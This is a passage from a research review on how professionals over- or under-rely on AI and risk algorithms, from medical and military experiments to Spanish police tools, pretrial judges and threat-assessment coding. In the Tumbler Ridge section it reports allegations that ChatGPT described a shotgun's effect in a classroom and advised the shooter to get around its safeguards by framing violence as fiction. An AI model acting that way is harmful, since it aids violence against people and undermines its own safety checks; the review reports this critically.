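Most of the experiments below test commission, which is easier to study because a researcher can plant a wrong answer and count how many people accept it. Testing omission requires giving people a chance to notice something the machine never mentioned. Threat assessors have at least as much reason to worry about omission, but these experiments provide little evidence about it.

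### From aviation research to a test with cadets

Research on automation bias began in aviation. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka wrote in 1996 that automated systems can become a "heuristic replacement", or shortcut, for "vigilant information seeking and processing" (quoted in Horowitz and Kahn). They returned to the question with Mark Burdick in 1999 in *Does automation bias decision-making?* The automated aids of the 1990s didn't justify every answer in writing, so these early studies are a better guide to the concept than to how people respond to language models.

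Horowitz and Kahn studied reliance on AI in a national security setting, using a survey experiment on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants saw an aircraft for seven or ten seconds and decided from its wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

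Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. After advice from an AI, the predicted rate was 20% for those who knew least about AI, 25% for those who knew somewhat more and 16% for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident. They may be right, but changing an answer is not always over-reliance, because much of the advice was correct. Participants also had good reason to accept help, since they got only 2.65 of five practice rounds right on average, when tossing a coin would get 2.5.

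In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared the results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. They measured over-reliance only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against the picture. Their statistical model predicted that when the AI was wrong, cadets would switch to the AI's answer 8.3% of the time and members of the public 18.2% of the time.

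Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training in decision-making and AI may explain the difference, but acknowledge they can't prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public. The model adjusts for this, but it can't adjust for every difference between cadets tested in 2025 and members of the public tested in 2022.

The cadets changed their answers about as often for a human analyst as for an AI. They changed them nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser, human or AI, as thoroughly tested. Some of what researchers count as automation bias may therefore be an ordinary willingness to take advice. Researchers can't distinguish the two unless the experiment also includes a human adviser.

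### Doctors with wrong advice from an AI

Cadets identifying aircraft in a survey are very different from experts working through a case file. Experiments on doctors are more comparable, and some of them found much stronger effects.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to give the radiologists confidence in the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so even they misrated more than half of the mammograms that had wrong suggestions.

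These figures somewhat exaggerate the harm from wrong suggestions, because they compare them with right suggestions, which may have improved accuracy. A comparison with no advice would separate the two effects. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals that included this baseline. Correct AI advice raised the chance of a right decision tenfold (presumably the odds, since a probability above 10% can't increase tenfold). Wrong advice pushed accuracy significantly below the no-advice baseline.

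*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given unaltered recommendations. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

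That average covers all six cases. If the harm fell only on the three with planted errors, the loss there was about 28 points. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and according to NEJM Clinician about 70% of participants did so, so the loss among those who read the wrong advice was probably larger still. The trial shows that bad advice leads to worse diagnoses than good advice does, even among doctors with training in AI. But it also lacked a group without AI, so it can't show how many of the doctors would have got those cases right on their own, or how much of the loss was over-reliance.

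Newer models don't remove the problem, since researchers can plant errors in any model's output. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, gave all participants some wrong advice. Those who also saw warning cues scored 7.6 points higher.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* is harder to interpret. After a misleading response from a language model, physicians' second diagnoses often stayed the same or got worse, and showing them the model's reasoning didn't help. But an unchanged answer isn't over-reliance, and may mean that the physician ignored the response. The estimate is also very imprecise, with an odds ratio of about 46 and a confidence interval from 6 to almost 5,900.

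The most informative experiment on reliance is in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built CORA, which uses a language model to search guidelines, textbooks and case reports and give an answer with citations. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They answered first on their own, then saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

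Because every physician gave an answer before seeing the advice, Chanda and colleagues could count both over-reliance and under-reliance. In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. The physicians gave up the right answer in 17 of these, or 35%. In another 171 decisions, the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right. The physicians failed to switch to the right answer in 61 of these, or 36%. They were therefore about equally prone to the two mistakes, but under-reliance was possible in more than three times as many decisions.

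These counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. Physicians would have scored about five points higher if they had accepted everything, but they would also have given up all 48 right answers instead of 17. These real doctors faced the same trade-off as in the invented example, which is why "rely less on the machine" would have been poor general advice for them.

Physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 decisions when they thought at least one cited source supported CORA's wrong answer, but in only 2 of 25 when they thought none did. These numbers are small, and the physicians judged the sources after seeing the answer. Physicians already persuaded by the answer may have read its sources more generously, so the citations may not have caused all of the difference.

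Assessors should still take the risk of over-reliance seriously, because machine codings come with evidence from the file. ChatGPT-4o gave Mr Z the wrong code for criminal violence, based on an old arrest for assault that was in his file. An assessor who checked only whether the evidence existed would have accepted that code.

### Experts who turn down good advice

The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement even when there is good reason to think the machine is more reliable. For example, in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification.

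A randomised trial published in 2024 suggests that doctors may waste good advice too. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* recounts that 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. Those with the model had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it. The doctors may not have believed the model when it was right, or they may have asked it poor questions and never seen the answers it could have given, but the scores alone don't show which.

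*Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment* (van Gerwen, Papotti and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in cybersecurity, where "threat intelligence" means information about attacks on computer systems. Each participant read eight reports from the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre and saw a final recommendation labelled as coming from either a human expert or an AI. Participants tended to disagree with the recommendation when it was labelled as coming from an AI. Those with more security expertise tended to agree with recommendations, while expertise in machine learning made no difference.

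The participants didn't regard the AI's recommendations as more biased than the human's, so suspicion of bias doesn't explain why they disagreed. They were 57 master's students with varying experience, and van Gerwen and colleagues say that professionals still need to be tested. The study measured agreement rather than accuracy, so the students may have under-relied on sound recommendations, or the AI label may have usefully prompted them to check poor ones.

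Kahn and colleagues report aversion, the rejection of right advice from the AI, in 44.4% of trials for cadets and 45.1% for the public, far more often than either group followed wrong advice. This comparison is hard to accept as it stands. The count is supposed to include only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but it contains 1,592 trials for the public. That is close to the 1,560 expected if it included every easy round with AI advice (702 people × 5 rounds × 4/9, since four of the nine conditions used an AI).

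The advice would have been right in about half of those rounds. The 718 rejections probably include people who already had the right answer and so had nothing to change, because otherwise people would have turned down roughly nine out of ten correct recommendations. Kahn and colleagues warn that someone who keeps an answer may be confident in it without distrusting the AI.

### Why people defer

Workload is the most familiar explanation for over-reliance, because a person with too many cases and too little time has less attention for each code. Horowitz and Kahn found that people changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which gave them less time or hid more of the aircraft. Some of that extra reliance was reasonable, because the participants had less evidence of their own.

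The effort of checking matters even when nobody is in a hurry. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer more to an AI as its output becomes harder to verify. Suppose a machine gets 95% of TRAP-18 codes right and an assessor needs ten minutes to check each one against the file. Checking all 18 takes three hours and finds 0.9 errors on average. Acklin needed three hours to code Mr Z's file without a machine. At that rate, an assessor can save time only by leaving some codes unchecked. Her temptation to defer comes as much from the tool's purpose, which is to save time, as from any flaw in her reasoning.

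People also defer more to a machine that has been right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. This may be why Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists, who had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row, did so badly when the suggestions were wrong. A more accurate machine makes fewer errors, but its users may catch a smaller share of them.

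Organisations can add to a machine's authority. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita discuss the British Post Office scandal, in which a faulty accounting system that used no AI led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches. Officials trusted the system even though it was unlikely that so many branch managers were thieves. One researcher they quote blames management rather than technology. If a threat assessment unit required written reasons for rejecting a machine's code but none for accepting it, its staff would learn to accept the code even when they disagreed with it.

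Language models might make deference worse because a confident, grammatical justification can make a weak code look carefully considered. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes this as plausible but found no studies that had tested it directly. The CORA results come closest, though they concern citations rather than style. Justifications can also expose errors, as ChatGPT-4o's did on Mr Z's supposed failure to join a group. Their effect probably depends on whether the assessor compares them with the definition or only notices that they sound sensible.

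Finally, people may feel less responsible for a decision when a machine helps make it. The registration of the Pakistani trial, which MedPath reproduces, lists this diffusion of responsibility as a possible cause, along with fatigue, overconfidence in technology and the habit of leaving mental work to a device. The published results don't separate these causes, so they remain hypotheses about why the doctors did worse. In a threat assessment team, several people already share responsibility. An assessor may accept a doubtful code from the AI because she expects a colleague to question it, while the colleague assumes she has checked it.

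### What researchers have tested on threat assessors

No known completed experiment has tested whether threat assessors accept wrong machine codings. The comparisons by Acklin and colleagues and by Riedman can't show whether people defer to the machine, because nobody in them saw the machine's answers before giving their own.

The medical figures may not apply to threat assessment. A dermatology question has a correct answer, and doctors often learn whether a diagnosis was right. Threat assessors seldom get such clear feedback, so they have fewer chances to learn when a machine's advice was wrong. But they usually discuss cases with colleagues, while the physicians in these experiments answered alone.

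A master's project at Brunel University of London comes closest to the missing test. The College of Policing's *AI-assisted risk assessment in investigative contexts* (2026) describes it as an online experiment of about ten minutes for people who work, or have worked, in law enforcement or intelligence. Participants read an invented counter-terrorism case over three screens, with five indicators: online searches, financial behaviour, associates, travel and purchases. Each indicator has a plausible innocent explanation, so none is conclusive on its own.

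A control group sees no AI output. Four other groups see a simulated AI risk score, the model's accuracy as a percentage, and a suggested action. All participants then briefly explain their decision. The study also addresses how responsible analysts feel once an AI appears to have resolved the uncertainty, so it could provide evidence on one proposed cause of deference.

The project began in July 2026 and was due to finish in September. No results seem to have appeared by early October. The target is at least 120 valid responses, or about 24 in each of the five groups. With groups that small, comparing two of them would reliably detect only a very large difference, such as 30% of one group choosing to act and 70% of the other.

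Even a clear result would answer a somewhat different question from whether experts over-rely on AI when coding threat assessments. The AI scores the whole person rather than coding each item. Fraud analysts and general investigators can take part, so few participants may have experience in threat assessment. The case is also deliberately ambiguous and has no correct answer, so the experiment can show whether an AI score changes people's decisions, but not whether they accept a score they could have recognised as wrong.

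Other work in the field relies on what practitioners say. *Risk Assessment and Human-AI Teaming*, a project of the British Centre for Research and Evidence on Security Threats (CREST), uses interviews and workshops to study how people and AI might work together in counter-terrorism risk assessment. In an earlier CREST survey, most terrorism risk assessors opposed using algorithms to replace human decisions, but an assessor can sincerely hold that view and still accept 18 machine codes at the end of a long day.

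## What happens when professionals use risk algorithms in real cases?

Professionals in different jobs treat risk algorithms very differently. Spanish police officers left the computer's score unchanged in 95% of domestic violence cases, while judges in a pretrial experiment departed from an algorithm's recommendation in 30% of cases. Neither figure shows whether the professionals or the algorithms were right. The clearest evidence comes from a child-welfare service where a fault had made some scores wrong and staff could overrule them. None of these systems codes TRAP-18 items, and the Spanish ones only add up points. But their users make decisions about real people, unlike the doctors and cadets in the experiments.

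### A score that officers can only raise

VioGén is the Spanish Interior Ministry's system for cases in which a woman reports violence by her partner or former partner. Of the deployed systems, it comes closest to threat assessment, because police use it to decide how much protection a particular woman needs from a particular man. It began in 2007 and covers Spain apart from Catalonia and the Basque Country. According to *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) by Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, an officer marks each of 35 indicators as present or not present. The software weights the indicators, adds up the weights and converts the total into one of five risk levels: unappreciated, low, medium, high or extreme. In the version used before 2019, a total above 21.886 meant medium risk and one above 34.715 meant high risk.

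Here the officer codes the items and the machine makes the overall judgement, which SPJ leaves to the assessor. The TRAP-18 study divided these tasks the other way round.

The woman has a right to police protection if her risk level is medium or higher, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. In 2021, 87% of the roughly 69,500 active cases were below medium. The designers had set the thresholds partly so that the number of cases at each level would match the resources available for protection. A "low" rating therefore reflects police resources as well as what the man is likely to do, and an officer who reads it only as an estimate of danger will be too reassured.

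Officers using VioGén, Spain's algorithm for forecasting gender violence, may raise the risk level but never lower it, and they seldom raise it. Nearly every account of VioGén reports that officers leave 95% of scores unchanged. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* traces that figure to a 2014 study. The ministry has since replaced the questionnaire, and the share of active cases at the lowest level fell from 68% in 2015 to 45% in 2021, so officers now see a different mix of scores. The 2014 study therefore can't show whether they still accept 95% of them.

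Eticas concludes from the 95% figure that officers are delegating their decision to the system. But Juan José López Ossorio, the psychologist in charge of VioGén, told ABC News that officers with long experience of the tool tend to trust its result, and that it reduces the bias in their own judgements. Neither source is neutral, since López Ossorio helped to build the system and the ministry had not acted on Eticas' offer of a free internal audit.

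Officers' behavior under pressure is a better clue. Eticas cites work from 2020 suggesting that they relied on the automatic score more when the pandemic increased their workload. If so, the tool's quality can't easily explain the change, since a heavier workload doesn't make the score more accurate. But Eticas gives no figures for the change, so this is only weak evidence that officers defer to the score.

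The ministry never gave Eticas the records used to build VioGén, so the audit relied on a public list of 1,000 women killed by partners or former partners and on interviews with survivors, lawyers and support groups. Only 35% of women knew their own risk score, according to Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*. A woman who doesn't know that the police have rated her "low" can't tell them what they have missed. Eticas concedes in a statement on the AI Incident Database that its sample doesn't represent victims in general.

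The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) found that, two years later, the government still had not released comprehensive data on how well VioGén works and had refused to allow an outside audit of the algorithm.

In 2019 the ministry added a second scale to the system, which assesses the risk of homicide and runs alongside the main score. It also added an automatic notice that alerts judges and prosecutors to the most serious cases and to those involving children at risk. *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (The New York Times, 2025) reported that the government announced a major overhaul in January 2025 after questions about the system's effectiveness. The overhaul may improve the score, but neither that improvement nor the old 95% figure would show whether officers correct the errors that remain.

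### What an override rate can and can't show

A low override rate is what one would expect from officers who defer to a bad tool. It is also what one would expect from careful officers with a good one. A little algebra shows how far apart the two can be. Let *u* be the share of women whom officers would place at a higher level than VioGén does if they judged alone. Let *d* be the share of those cases in which they leave the score as it is anyway. Then:

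share of scores raised = *u* × (1 − *d*)

Officers who raise 5% of scores and do not raise the other 95% may be deferring to different degrees. They are not deferring at all if they would independently raise 5% (*d* = 0), but if they would independently raise 20%, they are giving up their own view in three-quarters of the cases they would have raised (*d* = 0.75).

The upward-only rule also hides disagreement, because an officer who thinks a score is too high has to let it stand, and the statistics count her as agreeing. Officers also fill in the questionnaire themselves, so one who expects the score to be too low could mark a doubtful indicator as present and get the level she wants without an override.

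The override rate also doesn't show whether the overrides made the scores more accurate. Suppose a tool gives 1,000 scores, of which 100 are wrong, and its users change 50, an override rate of 5%. If all 50 changes correct wrong scores, the users have removed half the errors. If they instead choose the 50 scores at random, about five will be wrong and 45 right, so the users will introduce more errors than they correct.

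Three kinds of evidence can separate good overrides from bad ones. The first is a comparison with judgements that people made without seeing the score, which gives an estimate of *u*. The second is a known fault, which lets an investigator check whether people changed the faulty scores more often than the sound ones. The third is what happened afterwards, which is often the hardest to use because protection may prevent the violence that would have proved the officer right. Researchers whom Eticas cites point out that nobody can ethically leave a control group of women unprotected to measure this. They also warn that police data record rearrests and reconvictions, which are not the same as violence.

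Outcomes are somewhat easier to study in prisons. Catalonia routinely evaluates prisoners with RisCanvi, a tool for assessing the risk of reoffending, and a public justice-studies centre produces official statistics on recidivism. Researchers could therefore look at prisoners whose risk level staff had changed and check whether the staff's rating or the algorithm's better predicted reoffending. Staff decisions about leave and release would still affect the results.

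*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), which computer scientists wrote with that centre, concerns a further difficulty, model multiplicity, in which several models are about equally accurate overall but give different predictions for the same person. A prison psychologist who overrides one such model may be agreeing with another that is about as accurate. Counting her decision as resistance to "the algorithm" would then give too much importance to whichever model the prison service happened to install.

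### A bare number in the courtroom

The Basque police use their own instrument, the EPV-R, and share its score more widely than VioGén's was designed to be shared. AlgorithmWatch's *Basque Country* reports that the score goes to the judge in every case. The questionnaire has 20 questions, of which officers must ask at least 12, and a maximum score of 48 points. *Judging the algorithm* (Valdivia, Hyde-Vaamonde and García Marcos, 2022) examines what happens when the score reaches court.

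In one case, a woman, M, reported her former husband in 2018. He was stalking her and her daughter by walking near their home and ringing the entryphone. He had earlier complaints against him and had been under a restraining order. The EPV-R rated him low risk. The judge read the report, disregarded the score, assessed the risk as high and proposed another restraining order.

The judge's reasons look sound, but we can't use what happened next to check the decision. Valdivia and colleagues don't report what the man did, and a restraining order would have affected his behaviour anyway. The case shows that a judge can resist a score, but not how often judges do so or how often they are right to.

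The judge receives the EPV-R score without its item codes. When an officer leaves questions unanswered, the tool substitutes averages, and the judge isn't told how many answers were missing. Valdivia and colleagues interviewed a judge who had repeatedly tried and failed to find out what the scores were based on. Defence lawyers can cite a low score as a reason not to impose protective measures. An assessor who receives machine coding of the TRAP-18 is in a much better position than the judge, provided she also gets the evidence for each item and has time to read it.

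Had the judge been able to look behind the score, the published results would have been worrying. The psychologists who developed the original EPV tested it on 1,081 men whose partners had reported them, and with a cutoff of 10 points the results were these:

| | Scored 10 or more | Scored below 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Severe violence (269 men) | 129 | 140 |
| Less severe violence (812 men) | 151 | 661 |

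The tool missed 140 of the 269 severe cases, or 52%. Its overall accuracy was 73.1%, lower than the 75.1% that would have come from calling every man "less severe." Lowering the cutoff to 6 would have caught about 224 of the severe cases but also flagged about 444 of the others. The test was fairly easy because the tool was sorting violence that had already happened, in the same cases the developers had used to pick its 20 questions.

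The developers later gave extra points to the more informative questions, which produced the EPV-R. Valdivia and colleagues found no comparable error figures for the new version, so it may be more accurate, but judges who defer to it have not been shown its error rates.

"Low risk" can also mislead because it is relative to the group studied. The developers compared men already reported to the police, so a low score means low for that group, but a judge may easily take it to mean that the man is hardly dangerous. A threat assessment unit would face the same problem if it tested machine codings only on people of serious concern and then described some of them as low risk.

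### Scores that were known to be wrong

Unlike the Spanish studies, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) examines a real fault in a working system. The staff in the study take calls about possible child abuse or neglect and use a risk score to help decide which ones warrant an investigation. For a time, the software miscalculated some of the information on families' past contact with child welfare, so it showed staff incorrect scores.

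De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff used a risk algorithm's scores but didn't accept every one. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* notes in its summary of the study that staff drew on experience and outside information to send calls for investigation even when the score was low. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that staff's freedom to override the algorithm reduced the damage from faulty scores. The finding that staff didn't ignore the tool is important because people who ignored every score would also appear to have caught the faulty ones, without noticing any errors.

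This is good evidence against the idea that professionals inevitably defer to algorithms. The calls were real, whereas the experiments on doctors used hypothetical cases, and De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that people may behave differently in those. But the errors were easier to catch because the fault affected facts about a family's history, and staff could still look up the correct facts in the data system. If the software had given the right facts the wrong weights, staff would have seen nothing on the screen that contradicted the score.

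A language model that codes a threat assessment file can get a fact wrong or misinterpret the evidence. If it wrongly states that a man has no criminal record, an assessor who has the record can see the mistake. If it codes an ambiguous email as harmless, she has to interpret the email herself before she can disagree. If she works only from the model's summary, she lacks the separate access to the facts that protected the families in this study.

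There are also signs of the opposite tendency in the same line of work. Valdivia and colleagues cite Virginia Eubanks, who observed staff using a child-welfare algorithm in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Some wanted to change their own risk ratings after seeing the algorithm's score. That might be sensible if the score reminded them of something they had overlooked. But once they change the rating, the record no longer shows the disagreement, and an auditor would count two assessments where there was only one.

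### Judges who go their own way

Judges deciding whether to release someone before trial have deferred to algorithms far less than the Spanish police. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports what its authors believed was the first real-world randomised trial of how risk scores affect judges' decisions. It tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which helps US judges make these release decisions. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI and judicial decisions, judges who received PSA recommendations in a trial followed them 70% of the time.

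That 70% needs a baseline, just as the 95% does, because judges would have made many of the same decisions without the PSA. If they would have matched its recommendation in 65% of cases anyway, the PSA changed very little, but if they would have matched it in only 40%, it changed a lot. A randomised trial can supply this baseline because judges decide some cases without seeing the recommendation, but VioGén has no comparable trial.

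Judges sometimes do harm when they override the algorithm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) collects evidence from several American jurisdictions that judges often detain people whom the algorithm recommended releasing, and that they have often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. In these cases the override brought back a bias that the score might have limited. VioGén's upward-only rule would still allow such overrides.

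*Man and machine* describes a study of 62 judges in which some outperformed the algorithm's recommendations, apparently by using information it lacked. A statistical model predicted these judges' decisions better when the researchers gave it additional information about the cases, which suggests that the judges were using that information well. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, although the address said little about whether a defendant would misbehave before trial. With so few judges, these findings are only suggestive, but they fit the experience of many professions, where the "context" people consider can be a real warning sign or a prejudice.

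Reliance can also change over time. In Virginia, judges altered their sentencing when a risk tool was introduced but gradually came to rely on it less, according to a study that *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) summarises. A survey of the first few months would therefore have found much more influence than a later one. In a threat assessment team, reliance could fall if a tool irritates staff, or rise if they stop checking one that has never visibly failed.

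Some judges mostly ignore the risk score. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) uses interviews with 15 criminal court judges to describe their resistance to a sentencing risk tool in Pennsylvania. The sample probably over-represents judges who know such tools well, so it can't show how common resistance is. Agreement rates can also overstate how much judges rely on a tool, because a judge who never opens the risk report will often reach the decision it points to, and the court's statistics will record that she followed it.

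Judges and Spanish police officers may differ as much because of their jobs as because of their opinions of algorithms. Officers have just filled in the questionnaire themselves, and the system then assigns protection measures based on the result. Judges receive a score from outside and are used to weighing evidence prepared by others. Threat assessors have authority like that of judges but a workload like that of officers, so neither group's rate reliably predicts theirs.

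### An alarm that didn't reach the police

In all the earlier cases in this section, people accepted or changed an algorithm's score. In the months before the attack at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, software raised an alarm and people reportedly took it seriously, but no one told the police.

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home and then five students and an educator at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, before apparently shooting herself. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* (2026) reports that OpenAI had identified her ChatGPT account in June 2025. OpenAI confirmed that it considered referring the account to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but decided against it and banned the account. It contacted the police after the attack.

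The account of what happened inside OpenAI comes from anonymous sources. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that an automated review system flagged posts describing gun violence, and that about a dozen employees then debated whether to call the police. OpenAI said publicly that a referral required an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm, and that it had found no credible or imminent planning, according to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*.

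If these reports are right, the employees looked at the material and applied a rule about when to act. They neither trusted a false "safe" from the software nor dismissed its alarm, so over-reliance did not affect their decision. In terms of the earlier algebra, a reviewer's willingness to disagree with the software made no difference once the decision depended on imminence.

The threshold was much higher than the one in threat assessment. Under the TRAP-18 manual's rule of thumb, a single warning behaviour calls for active management, even if an attack isn't close. Assessors could disagree about whether violent scenarios typed into a chatbot amount to leakage. But a threat assessment team that was unsure could have made enquiries, which might have brought together facts held by different organisations. The RCMP had visited the family home several times over mental health concerns. OpenAI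 presumably didn't know that, and the RCMP apparently didn't know about the chats.

The decision looks easier in hindsight than it was. Many people describe violence to a chatbot because they are writing fiction, and OpenAI argued that needless referrals can distress young people and their families, such as when police turn up unannounced. One terrible miss isn't enough to judge the threshold fairly. That would also require knowing how many accounts raised similar concern in 2025 and how many of their owners hurt anyone.

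The content of the chats is still partly uncertain. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) covers allegations in *Mother Jones* magazine that ChatGPT vividly described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom and advised the shooter to get around its safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction. The magazine's article doesn't describe its sources. If the allegations are true, the fictional framing may also have made the chats harder for a human reviewer to interpret.

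### Do people lose the skill they stop using?

An assessor can correct a machine only if she can still code a file without it. People have worried for decades that automation weakens the skills it replaces. The most discussed recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres began to use an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. The doctors had the system on some days but not others. In the three months before it was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI. The drop remained after adjustment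 for the patients' age and sex.

Six percentage points is a large change for doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience. But the study only compared two periods, and other things changed between them. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may look less carefully, but Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which might have shown whether this happened.

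One result from Budzyń and colleagues makes deskilling look less certain. With AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than the 28.4% they had found before AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already declined. That is possible, but it is at least as plausible that the later patients had fewer adenomas or that the doctors were more rushed, either of which would lower the later detection rates both with and without AI.

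A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted the patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
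|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors clearly did better with AI. After the AI was removed, neither group's results differed significantly from those at the start. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp fell by an estimated 7% (plausible range: a 24% fall to a 12% rise). A modest loss of skill could therefore have gone undetected, but a loss as large as the 31% fall in the Polish estimate looks unlikely in this group.

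Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once people stop using AI. Yuichi Mori co-wrote both studies, so he is evidently not committed to either answer. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues also found that detection without AI did not decline, though Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may improve over that time for other reasons. *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in the Polish study.

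Applying this to coding is largely guesswork, because a doctor has to spot a growth in a moving image, whereas an assessor can reread a paragraph. But the mechanism Budzyń and colleagues propose could still apply. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less when AI was marking growths for them. An assessor who expects a machine to find the relevant passages might similarly skim the file. If she kept skimming when she had no machine, she would miss things she used to find.

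The Norwegian doctors also had plenty of chances to recover old habits, because they aimed for at least 100 examinations in each phase. A threat assessor who spends three hours on a file and sees a few serious cases a month might take far longer to recover them. Even the less experienced doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study began, so their results are weak evidence about an assessor who has never coded a file alone.

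A decline in skill would also be harder to notice, because threat assessment teams have no monthly measure like a colonoscopy unit's detection rate. If an assessor's unaided coding got worse while she worked with a machine, her final codes might look as good as ever until the machine made a mistake she would once have caught.

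## How does confirmation bias enter a coding?

An assessor who has lost none of her skill can still misread a file, because she seldom opens one without some idea of what it will show. That idea can influence which records she asks for, how she reads them, when she stops and what she concludes from the codes. The best experimental evidence comes from forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, whose risk scores tended to favour the side they thought had hired them. Police officers and mental health practitioners also trusted an AI more when it agreed with them, so using AI doesn't by itself remove this bias.

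### One file, from referral to judgement

A prior belief could easily enter the coding of Mr Z's file, from the TRAP-18 study by Acklin and colleagues. After his bomb threats in May 2022, FBI agents interviewed him at home for 45 minutes and agreed that he was harmless and "doesn't have the means". He was under arrest two weeks later and eventually faced seven federal counts. An assessor could therefore have started reading the same emails in the belief that he was a nuisance the FBI had already looked into, or that this was a serious bomb-threat case.

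Either label carries some information, since the agents had met him and a prosecutor thought the evidence worth taking to court. The label biases the coding when the assessor counts it twice, once as a fact about the case and again in how she reads every email.

Her belief then affects which records she requests. The guide to the TRAP-18 recommends an interview, conversations with people who know the person, and public records. Much of Mr Z's file is his own account. It mentions that his fourth wife sought a restraining order, but not what she told the court. An assessor who thinks he won't act may not request her petition, while one who thinks he is dangerous may ask for it first. If the petition described a planned assault, the assessor who didn't request it would code his history of criminal violence as absent, and nobody reading her codes would see that a document was missing.

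A coder's existing beliefs have more influence when the facts are ambiguous. Mr Z went to a segregation unit while in custody. He said this was because he had accidentally spilled hot water on an inmate who was bothering him. A reader who already sees him as violent will doubt the word "accidentally", while one who sees him as a harmless eccentric may not notice it. Whoever compiled the file had also interpreted some of his behaviour already, calling his manner "arrogant" and writing that he "boasts", and both the experts and ChatGPT-4o received these interpretations as case material.

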